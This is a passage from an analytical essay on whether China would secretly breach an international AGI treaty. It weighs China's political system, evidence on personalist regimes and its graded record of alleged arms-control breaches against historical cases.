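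The press and the opposition did expose some of this. The *Manchester Guardian* reported on the army's dealings with the Soviet Union in December 1926, the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann denounced them in parliament, and the government lost a confidence vote. But the flying school stayed open until 1933. In 1931, a German court convicted the magazine editor Carl von Ossietzky of betraying military secrets for publishing an article that exposed hidden military aviation, a treaty breach.

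Foreign inspectors did more to restrain Germany than its own institutions did. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how Allied officials supervised German disarmament on site. Even the French, who wanted to be strict with Germany, admitted that this worked. When the Allies wound the supervision down in the 1920s, the British worried that they could no longer tell whether Germany was complying. The inspectors also had no access to Lipetsk and Kazan, which were on Soviet territory.

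South Korea's breach was much smaller. In 2004, it told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, that scientists at a state institute had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%, not far below weapons grade. It also admitted that scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in the early 1980s. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA required it to declare this work, but it had not. South Korea was a dictatorship at the time of the plutonium experiment, but by 2000 it had been a democracy for more than a decade.

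The South Korean government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. If so, South Korea failed to police its own laboratory, but its leaders did not decide to deceive anyone. The quantities were also far too small for a weapon. Still, neither the press nor the opposition had uncovered the enrichment in the four years since it happened. It came out when South Korea had to make fuller declarations under a stricter inspection agreement.

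Israel hid a far larger project while violating fewer legal obligations. In the late 1950s, it began building a reactor at Dimona with French help and told the United States that the purpose was peaceful. American experts visited several times in the 1960s without finding the underground plant for separating plutonium. Building a bomb did not breach the NPT, which Israel has never joined, but Israel did mislead the United States, and it had bought heavy water for the reactor from Norway on a promise of peaceful use.

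Israel had competitive elections throughout its secret nuclear weapons program, though military censors kept its newspapers from reporting freely on it. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona nuclear site, gave the first detailed insider account in 1986, when he took photographs to the *Sunday Times* in London. Israeli agents abducted him, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison after a closed trial.

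The American response to such cases can distort our picture of who cheats. Shymanska (2018), in *The "Double Standard" of Nonproliferation*, finds that the United States tends to spare democratic countries that seek nuclear weapons, especially those aligned with it, while in most cases it coerces autocratic ones to give up. Cases that the United States handles quietly may not become as famous as those that lead to sanctions and Security Council debates, so a list of cheats drawn up from memory will probably contain too many autocracies.

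Democracies probably cheat less often than autocracies, and three cases are too few to show otherwise. But the cases do show that elections and a free press don't reliably prevent cheating. In Weimar Germany, a breach continued even after newspapers had reported it.

### Who can restrain a Chinese leader?

China lacks the checks that the argument describes. In 2016, Xi Jinping told state media that their job was to serve the Communist Party, and in 2017 the president of China's highest court told judges to resist the Western idea of judicial independence. No legal party opposes the Communist Party. If officials ordered a Chinese company to train a forbidden model, the company could not expect a judge to block the order, and no Chinese newspaper could safely report it.

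A dictator may still have to answer to other people inside the regime. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 without an election or a free press. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the political harm a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down. Foreigners have more reason to believe a threat if backing down would hurt the leader in this way.

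Foreign governments seem to take threats from single-party states about as seriously as threats from democracies. In military disputes between 1946 and 1999, countries threatened by a democracy responded with military action in an estimated 27% of cases. The estimate was about the same for threats from single-party states, but 48% for threats from personalist dictatorships, where one person controls appointments and the security services. These estimates account for differences in power, geography and alliances.

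So senior officials can punish the leader of a one-party state. But this gives little assurance that he would not secretly breach a treaty. Officials who would punish him for looking weak might welcome a covert project that worked. They could punish him for getting caught, which gives him a reason to be careful, but defending the treaty is not their role.

The reassuring figures for single-party states may not apply to Xi if he has become a personalist ruler, one whose colleagues could no longer remove him.

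### Personalist rule and nuclear weapons

The type of dictatorship also seems to affect whether a country tries to build nuclear weapons. Earlier researchers had found almost no difference between democracies and dictatorships, but Way and Weeks (2014) argue that they had lumped very different dictatorships together. Personalist dictators, they say, see the bomb as protection for their own rule and have fewer people around them who can object to the cost.

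The figures in the 2012 draft cover 1946 to 2009 and count each year of each regime separately. Personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4% of their years by one set of programme dates and 7% by another. For all other regimes, including democracies, the figures were 2.7% and 2.1%. Way and Weeks then controlled for the number of neighbouring countries, material and military resources, and income. When they also left out countries too small to build a bomb, the odds of pursuing one were about five or six times as high for personalist regimes.

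The comparison counts every year a regime spends pursuing a bomb, so the result could simply reflect slow programmes in personalist regimes. Libya, for example, spent more than thirty years on a bomb that it never built. Way and Weeks therefore also looked only at when programmes began. In their basic model, a personalist regime was about two and a half times as likely to start one in a given year. This result is less secure because it rests on only 15 or 17 programme starts, depending on the dates used.

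#### Does Xi's China fit the type?

Way and Weeks classified Mao Zedong as a personalist ruler but not Jiang Zemin, who led China in the 1990s. They wrote their draft in January 2012, ten months before Xi took power, and they mentioned "modern China" as a country where a professional bureaucracy could block some important policies. Their index for the years up to 1999 asks eight questions about a leader, which we can try to answer for Xi:

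- **Does high office depend on his favour, and does he choose most of the Politburo?** Largely yes. In 2022, he took a third term as party leader and filled the Politburo's top committee with allies.
- **Do specialists see the Politburo as a rubber stamp?** Many do, although outsiders can't observe its debates.
- **Does he personally control the security forces?** Mostly yes. He chairs the commission that commands the army and, since 2018, the armed police.
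- **Has he seriously disrupted the military hierarchy, or have dissenting officers gone to prison?** He has certainly disrupted it. In October 2025, the party expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the military commission. The official reason was corruption, so it is unclear whether any of them were dissenters.
- **Is his successor a relative or from the same clan?** He has no known successor.
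- **If he comes from the military, has he shut other officers out of decisions?** This doesn't apply, because Xi is a career party official.

By this measure, Xi is much closer to Mao than Jiang was. A regime does not have to be badly run for Way and Weeks to call it personalist, and they include Stalin's Soviet Union despite its developed bureaucracy. It seems fair to treat Xi's China as at least partly personalist, even though the Communist Party still runs a large and capable state, which makes China not much like Muammar Gaddafi's Libya.

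Even so, the nuclear finding is limited evidence about whether China would break an AI agreement. Way and Weeks studied which countries tried to build a nuclear weapon, and many of those countries had not promised to refrain. China had signed no treaty against nuclear weapons when it tested its first bomb in 1964. The main data also exclude countries once they have the bomb, so the study does not cover China's behavior after that test.

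The motive that Way and Weeks describe also fits China badly. They argue that a personalist dictator often fears that a competent army will overthrow him, but a weak army leaves him open to foreign attack. In their view, a nuclear programme solves this problem because scientists are less able than soldiers to stage a coup. Xi already has nuclear weapons and one of the world's strongest armies, so he doesn't need AGI to make up for a weak one, though he might want it for many other reasons.

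The lack of people who can say no to the leader does carry over. A leader who has removed his rivals can spend heavily on a secret project and ignore the diplomatic risk. But the same power lets him force reluctant generals to comply with a treaty, which a weaker leader might fail to do. Even personalist regimes pursued nuclear weapons in fewer than one in ten regime-years.

### Could Beijing keep a breach quiet?

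Beijing has more ways than Washington to silence the people who would know about a covert project. An engineer in a secret Chinese data centre would have no opposition politician to approach and no domestic newspaper that could publish the story. He could face a long prison sentence and might fear for his family. American whistleblowers also risk prison, as Snowden did, but a reporter can publish what they reveal and Congress can hold hearings on it.

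Insiders have revealed secrets from closed countries. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Iraq hid parts of its weapons programmes for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. In China, the army surgeon Jiang Yanyong revealed in 2003 that Beijing was hiding SARS cases.

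However, nobody can rely on defectors to come forward in time. The Soviet programme had been running for about fifteen years when Pasechnik defected. If AI keeps improving at anything like its present speed, a defector who came forward after fifteen years would be far too late.

Coe and Vaynman have a formal model of arms agreements that helps to show where a closed political system makes a difference. When other countries can watch a state only from outside, the model says that an agreement can hold if

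δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. G is how much better off the state would be if its secret work succeeded than if others caught and punished it, λ is the chance of success in a given period, and k is the cost of the work. The left-hand side is what the state can expect to lose. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, and τ is the chance that outsiders detect the work if it has not yet succeeded. The remaining term, δ, is the weight the state gives to the future.

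The condition does not include the state's type of government. A closed political system matters mainly because it lowers τ, the chance that outsiders detect the work. With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 10 for S, 20 for G and 0.5 for k, and leaving out δ, the temptation is 1.5. If the chance of detection is 50%, the expected loss is 5.5, so the state complies. If it is 2%, the expected loss falls to about 1.2, and the state cheats.

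On this model, secrecy is a reason for concern about China. But τ also depends on satellites, spies and intercepted messages, which work without a free Chinese press. If China accepted inspectors, they would raise the chance of detection further.

### Why closed countries resist inspectors

A closed country has more to lose from inspections than an open one, even when it is complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that an inspector who can confirm that a site contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it, or how strong the country's other forces are. Outsiders already know much of this about a country with a free press and privately owned facilities, but an inspection can reveal a great deal about a country where the army owns the sites and the government hides the state of its economy and armed forces.

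They think this problem largely explains why arms control is so rare under any kind of government. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. Democracies have the problem too. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed to verify any limits on armies and air forces because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses.

Iraq shows how badly outsiders can misread a state's refusal to cooperate with inspectors. Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam had good reason to fear them, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also handled his personal security, so inspectors who investigated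 it could have learned how to reach him.

American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide. In 2002, intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely from presumption, that the programmes were continuing. The lack of direct evidence did not surprise them, because Iraq had been so good at concealment before. The United States invaded the next year and found no such weapons. Anyone already sure that Beijing hides things may be tempted to reason the same way and treat an absence of evidence as a sign of China's skill at hiding it.

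A hawk could fairly point out that Saddam had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991 and planned to restart his programmes once sanctions ended. Both facts are good reasons not to trust a government that refuses inspection. But Iraq had the same ruler and political system when it was hiding weapons programmes and later when it had none to hide, so the political system can't explain the difference.

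If Beijing kept inspectors out of a military computing centre, it might be hiding a forbidden training run or protecting its missile software. Either way, Washington would be right not to be confident that China was complying, but the refusal would not prove that China was cheating.

### Would Chinese leaders choose to cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg infer from the importance of AI that a regime able to run a secret project would choose to do so. They write that several regimes see the most advanced AI as essential, and that the chance of a treaty limiting such work in autocracies is therefore "essentially zero". The premise may well be true, but the same reasoning would apply to a democracy that saw AI in the same way. An article in War on the Rocks argues more carefully that some past arms agreements worked partly because both sides accepted parity, and that a race that might give the winner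 a lasting monopoly on AI may offer no such basis for restraint.

The Soviet Union is a good test of whether one-party rule itself leads to cheating, because it both broke and kept major arms agreements. Its secret biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, plainly breached the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The R Street Institute cites the programme as a warning for AI. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but the convention did not provide for routine inspections.

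The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed very intrusive inspections. American inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy its missiles and kept a permanent presence outside a missile factory at Votkinsk. By 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles as the treaty required, more than twice as many as the United States.

One objection is that Mikhail Gorbachev, who signed the INF Treaty, was a reformer and Xi is not. The change of leadership did matter. Vaynman describes American officials arguing in September 1987 over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and she thinks this uncertainty probably helped produce the treaty. She argues that a government signs nothing when it is sure its rival will cheat. Political change in the rival country can make it less sure, and an agreement can then be worth the risk if monitoring is strong. Xi's China shows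 few signs of such change at present.

But Gorbachev's reforms can't fully explain Soviet compliance with the INF Treaty, because the biological weapons programme continued while he was in power. His government destroyed missiles in front of inspectors while it was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. Inspection is the obvious difference between the two cases, though the INF Treaty also gave Soviet leaders something they wanted, the removal of American missiles from Europe.

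Later events fit the same pattern fairly well. The INF inspections ended in 2001. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied the charge, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

A high chance of detection does not always deter a government, though. The Soviet Union built a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Soviet planners must have known that American satellites might spot it, and they did in 1983. The Soviet government admitted the breach six years later. The United States at least found out in time to protest and to make the radar an obstacle to further agreements.

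China's political system is therefore a good reason to think that a secret project would be easier to hide there than in the United States, and that fewer insiders would expose it. It is only a weak reason to think that Chinese leaders intend to cheat. Xi's personal power strengthens that reason somewhat, since few people could stop him if he decided to cheat. American negotiators should want stricter inspections in China than in a country with a free press, and they should not count on a Chinese whistleblower to make up for weak inspections.

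## China's record under arms control commitments

McGuire calls China's record of keeping arms control promises poor but names no promise that it broke. There are several candidates. In the 1990s, China supplied Pakistan with missiles that it had promised not to export, and a state-owned company sold Pakistan parts for enriching uranium after China joined the NPT. American officials also accuse China of running a biological weapons programme while belonging to a treaty that banned it and, since February 2026, of carrying out a secret nuclear test. Those two alleged activities are more like a hidden AI project, but the evidence for them is weaker.

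This section sorts alleged breaches into three grades. A breach is *established* if good evidence shows both what China did and that a commitment forbade it. It is *disputed* if a government makes a specific accusation, China contests it, and outsiders can't determine who is right. It is *unproven* if even the accuser only suspects a breach.

The main accuser is the US State Department, which reports to Congress every year. Its 2025 report, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, uses "violation" when the department has concluded that a country broke a binding agreement, and "concern" when the facts or the law remain uncertain. It lists concerns about China but no violation. It also finds the United States in full compliance with all its obligations, a case in which the department is judging its own government. The Federation of American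 Scientists complained in *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that the 2020 edition offered little evidence. The department keeps some findings for secret annexes and may know more than it publishes.

### Biological weapons

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and promised never to develop, produce or keep biological weapons, and to destroy any it had or convert them to peaceful use. The US State Department assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. If so, China secretly continued a banned programme for several years after it joined.

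Little of the evidence in the 2025 report concerns those years. The department names two production sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, but dates production there to before 1972. It says China reportedly turned ricin, botulinum toxins and the germs that cause anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia into weapons, but does not say when. This evidence supports the view that China once had a programme, but gives no public proof that the programme continued after China promised to end it.

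China says that it has never developed biological weapons. The declarations it has sent the convention's other members every year since 1989 have never mentioned the two sites or any past offensive work. These declarations are politically but not legally binding, so an omission does not in itself break the convention. But the omissions leave other countries unable to judge whether China destroyed what it had, and the State Department says it has no information that China did. That is a fair complaint about secrecy, but it does not show that China still has the weapons. Iraq also failed to prove that it had destroyed weapons that no longer existed.

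The department is separately concerned about China's current research. Chinese military medical institutions study toxins, including toxins from marine animals, and China's declarations omit the marine work. The convention allows such research for protection or medicine, so whether the work is permitted depends on its quantities and purpose, which outsiders can rarely see. The department calls this only a concern, whereas it states that Russia and North Korea are violating the convention. In its 2005 report, the department went further on China and judged that it kept some elements of an offensive capability in violation of the convention.

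China has done little to resolve these doubts. The Washington Times (2021), drawing on that year's compliance report, reported that Chinese officials missed a video meeting on the subject in 2020, citing technical problems. A State Department official told The Washington Times (2024) that China had been postponing the regular consultations on chemical and biological weapons since 2020.

According to The Washington Times (2022), two former heads of the department's arms control work, Thomas DiNanno and Paula DeSutter, accused the Biden administration of playing down Chinese violations rather than exaggerating them. They said the 2021 report left out secret virus research. DiNanno later returned to government and made the nuclear testing accusation.

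The claim that China kept its old programme after 1984 is disputed. A present-day breach is unproven.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has far stronger checks. Members declare their past weapons facilities and relevant chemical plants, and international inspectors visit them. A member can also demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, though no country is known to have done so. China ratified the convention in April 1997 and submitted its first declarations in 1998, which included former production facilities.

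In its *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024), the State Department says it "cannot certify" that China has met its obligations. This is a weaker finding than certified non-compliance, the category in which the department places Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria. Russia is in that category partly for poisoning people with nerve agents. The finding on China is based on research interests. Scientists at a Chinese military institute have expressed interest in military uses of drugs such as fentanyl, and other Chinese organisations have run military research on animal venoms and marine toxins.

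China replied in November 2023 that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement, but this did not address the American concern that it might be developing fentanyl as an aerosol. China had also opposed a 2021 decision by the convention's members that police cannot legitimately use aerosols of drugs that act on the central nervous system. With Iran, Russia and Syria, it argued that the convention lets each country choose its own law enforcement methods. A government that wanted to keep a loophole open would argue this way, but China made the argument in public.

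NTI's *China Chemical Overview* quotes the State Department's 2010 finding that it could not confirm whether China had fully declared its past chemical weapons work, including transfers to another country. As an example of a possible violation, the overview cites a spill of nitrogen mustard, a blistering agent, at a pharmaceutical factory. No breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention has been proven.

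### The alleged nuclear test of June 2020

China tested nuclear weapons 45 times between 1964 and 1996. It did not hide the last tests. On 8 June 1996, it tested another device while diplomats in Geneva were finishing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) and after the other nuclear powers had stopped testing. The United Nations' *Delegates at Disarmament Conference Regret Chinese Nuclear Test* (1996) records that several delegations protested. China tested once more in July, announced a moratorium and signed the treaty that September.

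The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but it is not in force because some countries, including China and the United States, have not ratified it. As a signatory, China must not defeat the treaty's purpose. It has also made a political promise to observe a moratorium on nuclear tests.

On 6 February 2026 DiNanno, by then under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China "probably" carried out tests or experiments related to nuclear weapons in 2018, without concluding that they broke the treaty.

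DiNanno said China hid the explosion by "decoupling" it, which means setting it off in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, later used data from a monitoring station in Kazakhstan to put the time at 9:18 GMT and the magnitude at 2.75. He said it was probably an explosion, of a kind not typical of mining, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

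On the day of the accusation, Robert Floyd, head of the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network, seemed to contradict Washington. He said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test (CTBTO, 6 February 2026). But he added that it reliably detects only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. Eleven days later, he said the network had picked up two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, far below the 500-tonne level, and that this data alone could not show what caused them (CTBTO, 17 February 2026). The coordinates he gave put the events about 60 km apart, though location estimates for such faint signals can be far off.

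Decoupling could explain a signal that small. The largest recorded effect, in a salt dome, cut an explosion's apparent size by a factor of 70. Liang reports that American scientists expect a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock such as the granite at Lop Nur, China's test site. A 300-tonne explosion there would look like one of about 8 to 15 tonnes, which is below the network's general threshold. At a known test site, however, analysts can sometimes detect explosions of a few tonnes by comparing a new signal with recordings of old tests.

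Independent analysts have not settled the question:

- NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal with some features of an explosion. It warned that natural earthquakes can look the same when only one good station records them, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.
- The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found nothing conclusive in satellite images (CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*).
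- No other government or intelligence service had confirmed the accusation by mid-February 2026, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from a Polish institute of international affairs.

China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless and said that Washington had invented a pretext for resuming its own tests. The timing gives this some support. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test again "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno cited that announcement just before accusing China. In August 2026 Yeaw was still citing the suspected Chinese tests to justify American preparations (Salem 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). The State Department had also left the 2020 event out of its April 2025 report, in which it found no new testing issue that it could make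 public. But the department may have been waiting to declassify the intelligence, and the accusation could be true even if Washington had a motive to make it.

The evidence points to a real event of unknown cause, so the breach is disputed. China could make its denial more convincing by allowing seismic stations closer to Lop Nur. Yeaw says that in talks it refused to allow them as close as the United States does at its own site in Nevada. The treaty provides for on-site inspections in such cases, but only once it is in force, which both governments are helping to delay by not ratifying it.

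### Nuclear help to Pakistan

China's help to Pakistan in the early 1980s was more dangerous than anything else in its record, but it broke no treaty. By 1983, American officials had concluded that China was helping Pakistan develop a nuclear weapon. A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment programme, later wrote that China supplied a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. Libya, which had bought a weapon design from Khan's network, handed over papers in 2004 that included text in Chinese. The evidence that China helped Pakistan build a bomb is strong, though Beijing denied it.

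In January 1984, when China was outside the NPT, Premier Zhao Ziyang said at the White House that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. If he meant the past as well as the future, his statement was false. It is less clear whether China gave further help with the bomb afterward.

China joined the NPT in March 1992 as one of the five recognised nuclear powers. The treaty forbids it to help any other country build a bomb, or to supply specialised enrichment equipment unless the IAEA can inspect the material that goes through it. In 1994 and 1995, a subsidiary of the China National Nuclear Corporation sold Khan's laboratory about 5,000 ring magnets, which support the spinning rotors of gas centrifuges. The IAEA had no access to the laboratory.

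The sale was almost certainly a breach, given who the buyer was, and China was responsible for it because the seller was state-owned. But it is unproven that China's leaders decided to deceive anyone. The order was worth only about $70,000, so the company could plausibly have filled it without asking Beijing. China said that its nuclear trade with Pakistan was peaceful. The Clinton administration accepted that it had no evidence that senior Chinese leaders knew of the sale, and it imposed no sanctions. In May 1996 China promised not to assist any nuclear facility that lacked IAEA inspections.

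In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members promise not to sell reactors to countries that keep part of their nuclear industry closed to inspection, as Pakistan does. China had already agreed to build reactors at Chashma, in Pakistan, and existing contracts were exempt. It then built two more there, claiming that an earlier agreement covered them. The United States disagreed. China built the reactors openly and under IAEA inspection, so this was a dispute over an exemption rather than a secret breach.

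### Missile exports

The best evidence of broken promises concerns missiles. China never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement whose members limit exports of missiles able to carry 500 kg at least 300 km. It made its promises to Washington instead, usually in return for relief from sanctions:

1. In November 1991, and in writing in February 1992, China said it would observe the regime's guidelines. The United States lifted sanctions.
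2. By the end of 1992, reports had emerged that China was shipping M-11 missiles to Pakistan. The United States imposed new sanctions in August 1993, citing missile components.
3. In October 1994 China promised not to export missiles "inherently capable" of the 300 km range with a 500 kg load. The United States lifted the new sanctions.
4. In November 2000 Washington formally concluded that Chinese entities had supplied Pakistan with complete missiles. It waived the penalties because China had promised not to help any country develop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons.
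5. In September 2001 the United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese company for supplying Pakistan's missile programme again.

China answered partly by giving the M-11's range as 280 km, just short of the limit. But the missile achieves roughly that range with a load of about 800 kg and can fly further with 500 kg, which is why American negotiators wanted the word "inherently". Secretary of State James Baker had also said in 1991 that the first promise covered the M-11. China could have made a reasonable case for a loophole if it had done so openly before shipping the missiles. Instead, it denied for years that it had sent complete ones.

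The breach is established, though China broke a political promise rather than a treaty. The case also shows that violations can be detected without being punished. American intelligence spotted the shipments early, but the Clinton administration took about eight years to declare that China had sent complete missiles. That finding would have triggered heavy sanctions while the administration was trying to improve relations and trade with China.

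China issued formal missile export controls in 2002, and sales of complete missiles of this kind to Pakistan appear to have stopped. Sales of parts continued. The United States imposed sanctions on Chinese suppliers to Pakistan's missile programme in 2023 and 2024, but the State Department does not mention China in the missile chapter of its 2025 report.

| Commitment | Alleged breach | Accuser and evidence | China's answer | Grade |
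|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (joined 1984) | Kept an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s | State Department; little public evidence for the years after 1984 | Never had such weapons | Disputed |
| The same | Toxin research for weapons | State Department "concern" | Denies any weapons work | Unproven |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (ratified 1997) | Research on drugs and toxins as weapons | State Department "cannot certify" compliance | Does not use fentanyl in policing | Unproven |
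| CTBT signature and testing moratorium (1996) | Small hidden test in June 2020 | US officials; faint seismic signal | Groundless; a pretext for American tests | Disputed |
| No nuclear treaty before 1992 | Bomb design and uranium for Pakistan | US intelligence; Khan; papers from Libya | Denied helping | Help well supported, but no treaty broken |
| NPT (joined 1992) | Ring magnets for Pakistan, 1994–95 | US intelligence | Trade was peaceful | Established; leaders' knowledge unproven |
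| Missile promises of 1991–92 | M-11 missiles for Pakistan | US intelligence; formal US finding in 2000 | M-11 below the limit; no complete missiles sent | Established |

### How China specialists read the record

Scholars who studied these cases in detail mostly describe a government that began with little interest in the rules, accepted them slowly and kept some much better than others. In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), Evan Medeiros, who later ran Asia policy in President Obama's White House, traced China's export policies from 1980 to 2004. He found that American pressure and incentives did much to change those policies, and that China's leaders gradually came to see the spread of nuclear weapons as bad for China. China restrained its nuclear exports more readily than its missile exports. It had no part in writing the missile rules, and it resented American arms sales to Taiwan. Weak export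 controls also made it hard for the government to stop sales by its own companies.

China's 1997 promise about Iran supports Medeiros's account. China agreed to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran and dropped the planned sale of a uranium conversion plant. In return, the United States made it possible for American companies to sell China nuclear technology. China lost business but largely kept its word. The reward was valuable, and construction of a foreign plant in Iran would have been hard to miss.

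Ann Kent, an Australian scholar of China's role in international organisations, distinguishes several stages of compliance. A government can sign a treaty, file its reports and pass the necessary laws without changing what happens in practice. In *Beyond Compliance* (2007), she found that China's compliance had generally, though unevenly, improved as it became more involved in international bodies. Her stages fit the Biological Weapons Convention well, since China has filed declarations for decades but other countries still doubt that they are complete.

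Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard argues in *Social States* (2008) that China sometimes accepted limits that hurt it. His main example is the nuclear test ban. China had tested 45 times and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would preserve an American advantage in test data. China signed anyway, and Johnston thinks it did so partly because its diplomats did not want China to look like it was spoiling a treaty that almost everyone wanted. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Los Angeles Times that proof of a secret explosive test would severely damage China's reputation as a responsible nuclear power.

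These three books describe China before Xi took power, and Beijing has since become more suspicious of arms control. In a 2024 study of China's nuclear policy, Zhao argued that China's leaders see American hostility as the basic problem and believe a larger arsenal will make Washington accept China's rise. If he is right, technical proposals for limits will make little progress. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since accused "this certain country", plainly the United States, of undermining arms control by withdrawing from agreements. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. It withdrew openly, but the withdrawals give Chinese officials a reason to doubt that American restraint would last.

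This distrust makes a refusal to sign more likely. Its effect on cheating is harder to judge. A government that thinks the other side will withdraw has a motive to keep a hidden reserve, but it can also avoid that risk by not signing.

### Few commitments that bind China's main forces

No treaty limits how many nuclear warheads, missiles, ships or aircraft China may have. The NPT lets it keep a nuclear arsenal and requires it only to pursue disarmament talks in good faith, a duty so vague that critics accuse all five recognised nuclear powers of neglecting it. American officials say that China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 despite assurances to the contrary, but this growth did not break any treaty limit.

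China still declines to accept a limit on its nuclear warheads. The day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in February 2026, China's disarmament ambassador said it would not join talks with the two countries at this stage (Japan Today's *U.S. accuses China of secret nuclear testing* (2026)). China argues that it has a fraction of their weapons. When Trump raised "denuclearization" with Xi in May, the Chinese made no commitment, according to Trump's account in the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026).

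A 1997 agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan is one partial exception. It limits troops and weapons near their shared borders and lets the parties inspect one another. It has caused no major public dispute over Chinese cheating. It shows that China can accept inspectors near its army, at least when relations are improving and the limits require it to give up little.

The sample is therefore small, and the cases have little in common. Two of the best-supported charges concern exports, where the motive was money or friendship with Pakistan. None concerns a limit on something that Chinese leaders thought might decide their country's place in the world. A percentage of promises kept would mean very little, since reclassifying one disputed case would change it a lot.

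The list is also skewed in two directions. It makes China's record look worse because American officials look for failures and seldom publish a list of promises that China kept. Any cheating that went undetected is missing from the list, which makes the record look better.

### Why easy promises prove little

Even a perfect compliance record would not settle whether China would run a secret AGI project under an international agreement. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little of them. They measure a treaty's "depth" by how much it changes what a state would have done without it. Compliance with shallow treaties can be excellent without any enforcement, but in a deep treaty each party would gain more by cheating,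 so the others need to threaten a heavier punishment.

Keeping an easy promise is only weak evidence that a government is sincere. Suppose a sincere government keeps an easy promise 95% of the time, and an opportunist, which cheats whenever it would benefit, keeps it 90% of the time. One kept promise then multiplies the odds that a government is sincere by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and ten multiply them by about 1.7. If the promise were hard to keep, and sincere governments kept it 80% of the time but opportunists only 20%, one kept promise would multiply the odds by four. The percentages are invented, but the gap between easy and hard promises would remain with any similar numbers.

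By the same reasoning, a broken promise is more worrying when the promise was easy to keep. By the 1980s China had nuclear weapons and little military need for biological ones. If it kept a biological weapons programme after 1984, it broke a promise that should have been easy to keep. Bureaucratic inertia might explain that better than strategy, but neither explanation is reassuring.

The test ban is the best candidate for a demanding promise that China has kept, at least for large explosions. Sceptics can reply that China signed only after finishing the series of tests it wanted, as Downs and his colleagues would expect. Both readings are probably partly right. China stopped when it had less to lose by stopping, but it still gave up more than the countries that had tested many times as often.

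MIRI's draft treaty would be much deeper than any of these agreements. It would stop a large and growing industry and close off what both governments regard as a source of military power. Past compliance with shallow agreements can't show that China or the United States would keep this one. Downs and his colleagues would tell negotiators to worry less about the signatories' records and more about whether the penalty for cheating outweighs the gain.

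### The closest case to a secret AI project

China's alleged biological weapons programme after 1984 is the closest parallel to a secret AGI project. The State Department counts something as a biological weapons programme only if a country's leaders approved it, so the accusation implies that China's leaders approved the work, as they would a covert AI project. The work would have taken place inside China, in laboratories that could pass for medical research facilities, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect them. China would also have had to close an existing programme, as it would under an AI treaty, and governments may find it easier to let secret work continue than to start it.

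The comparison with biological weapons is weaker on scale, because a country can produce them in a few buildings with fermenters, while a serious attempt at AGI by present methods needs many thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The comparison fits an AI treaty's ban on research better, since a few scientists testing new training methods would look much like a few scientists studying toxins.

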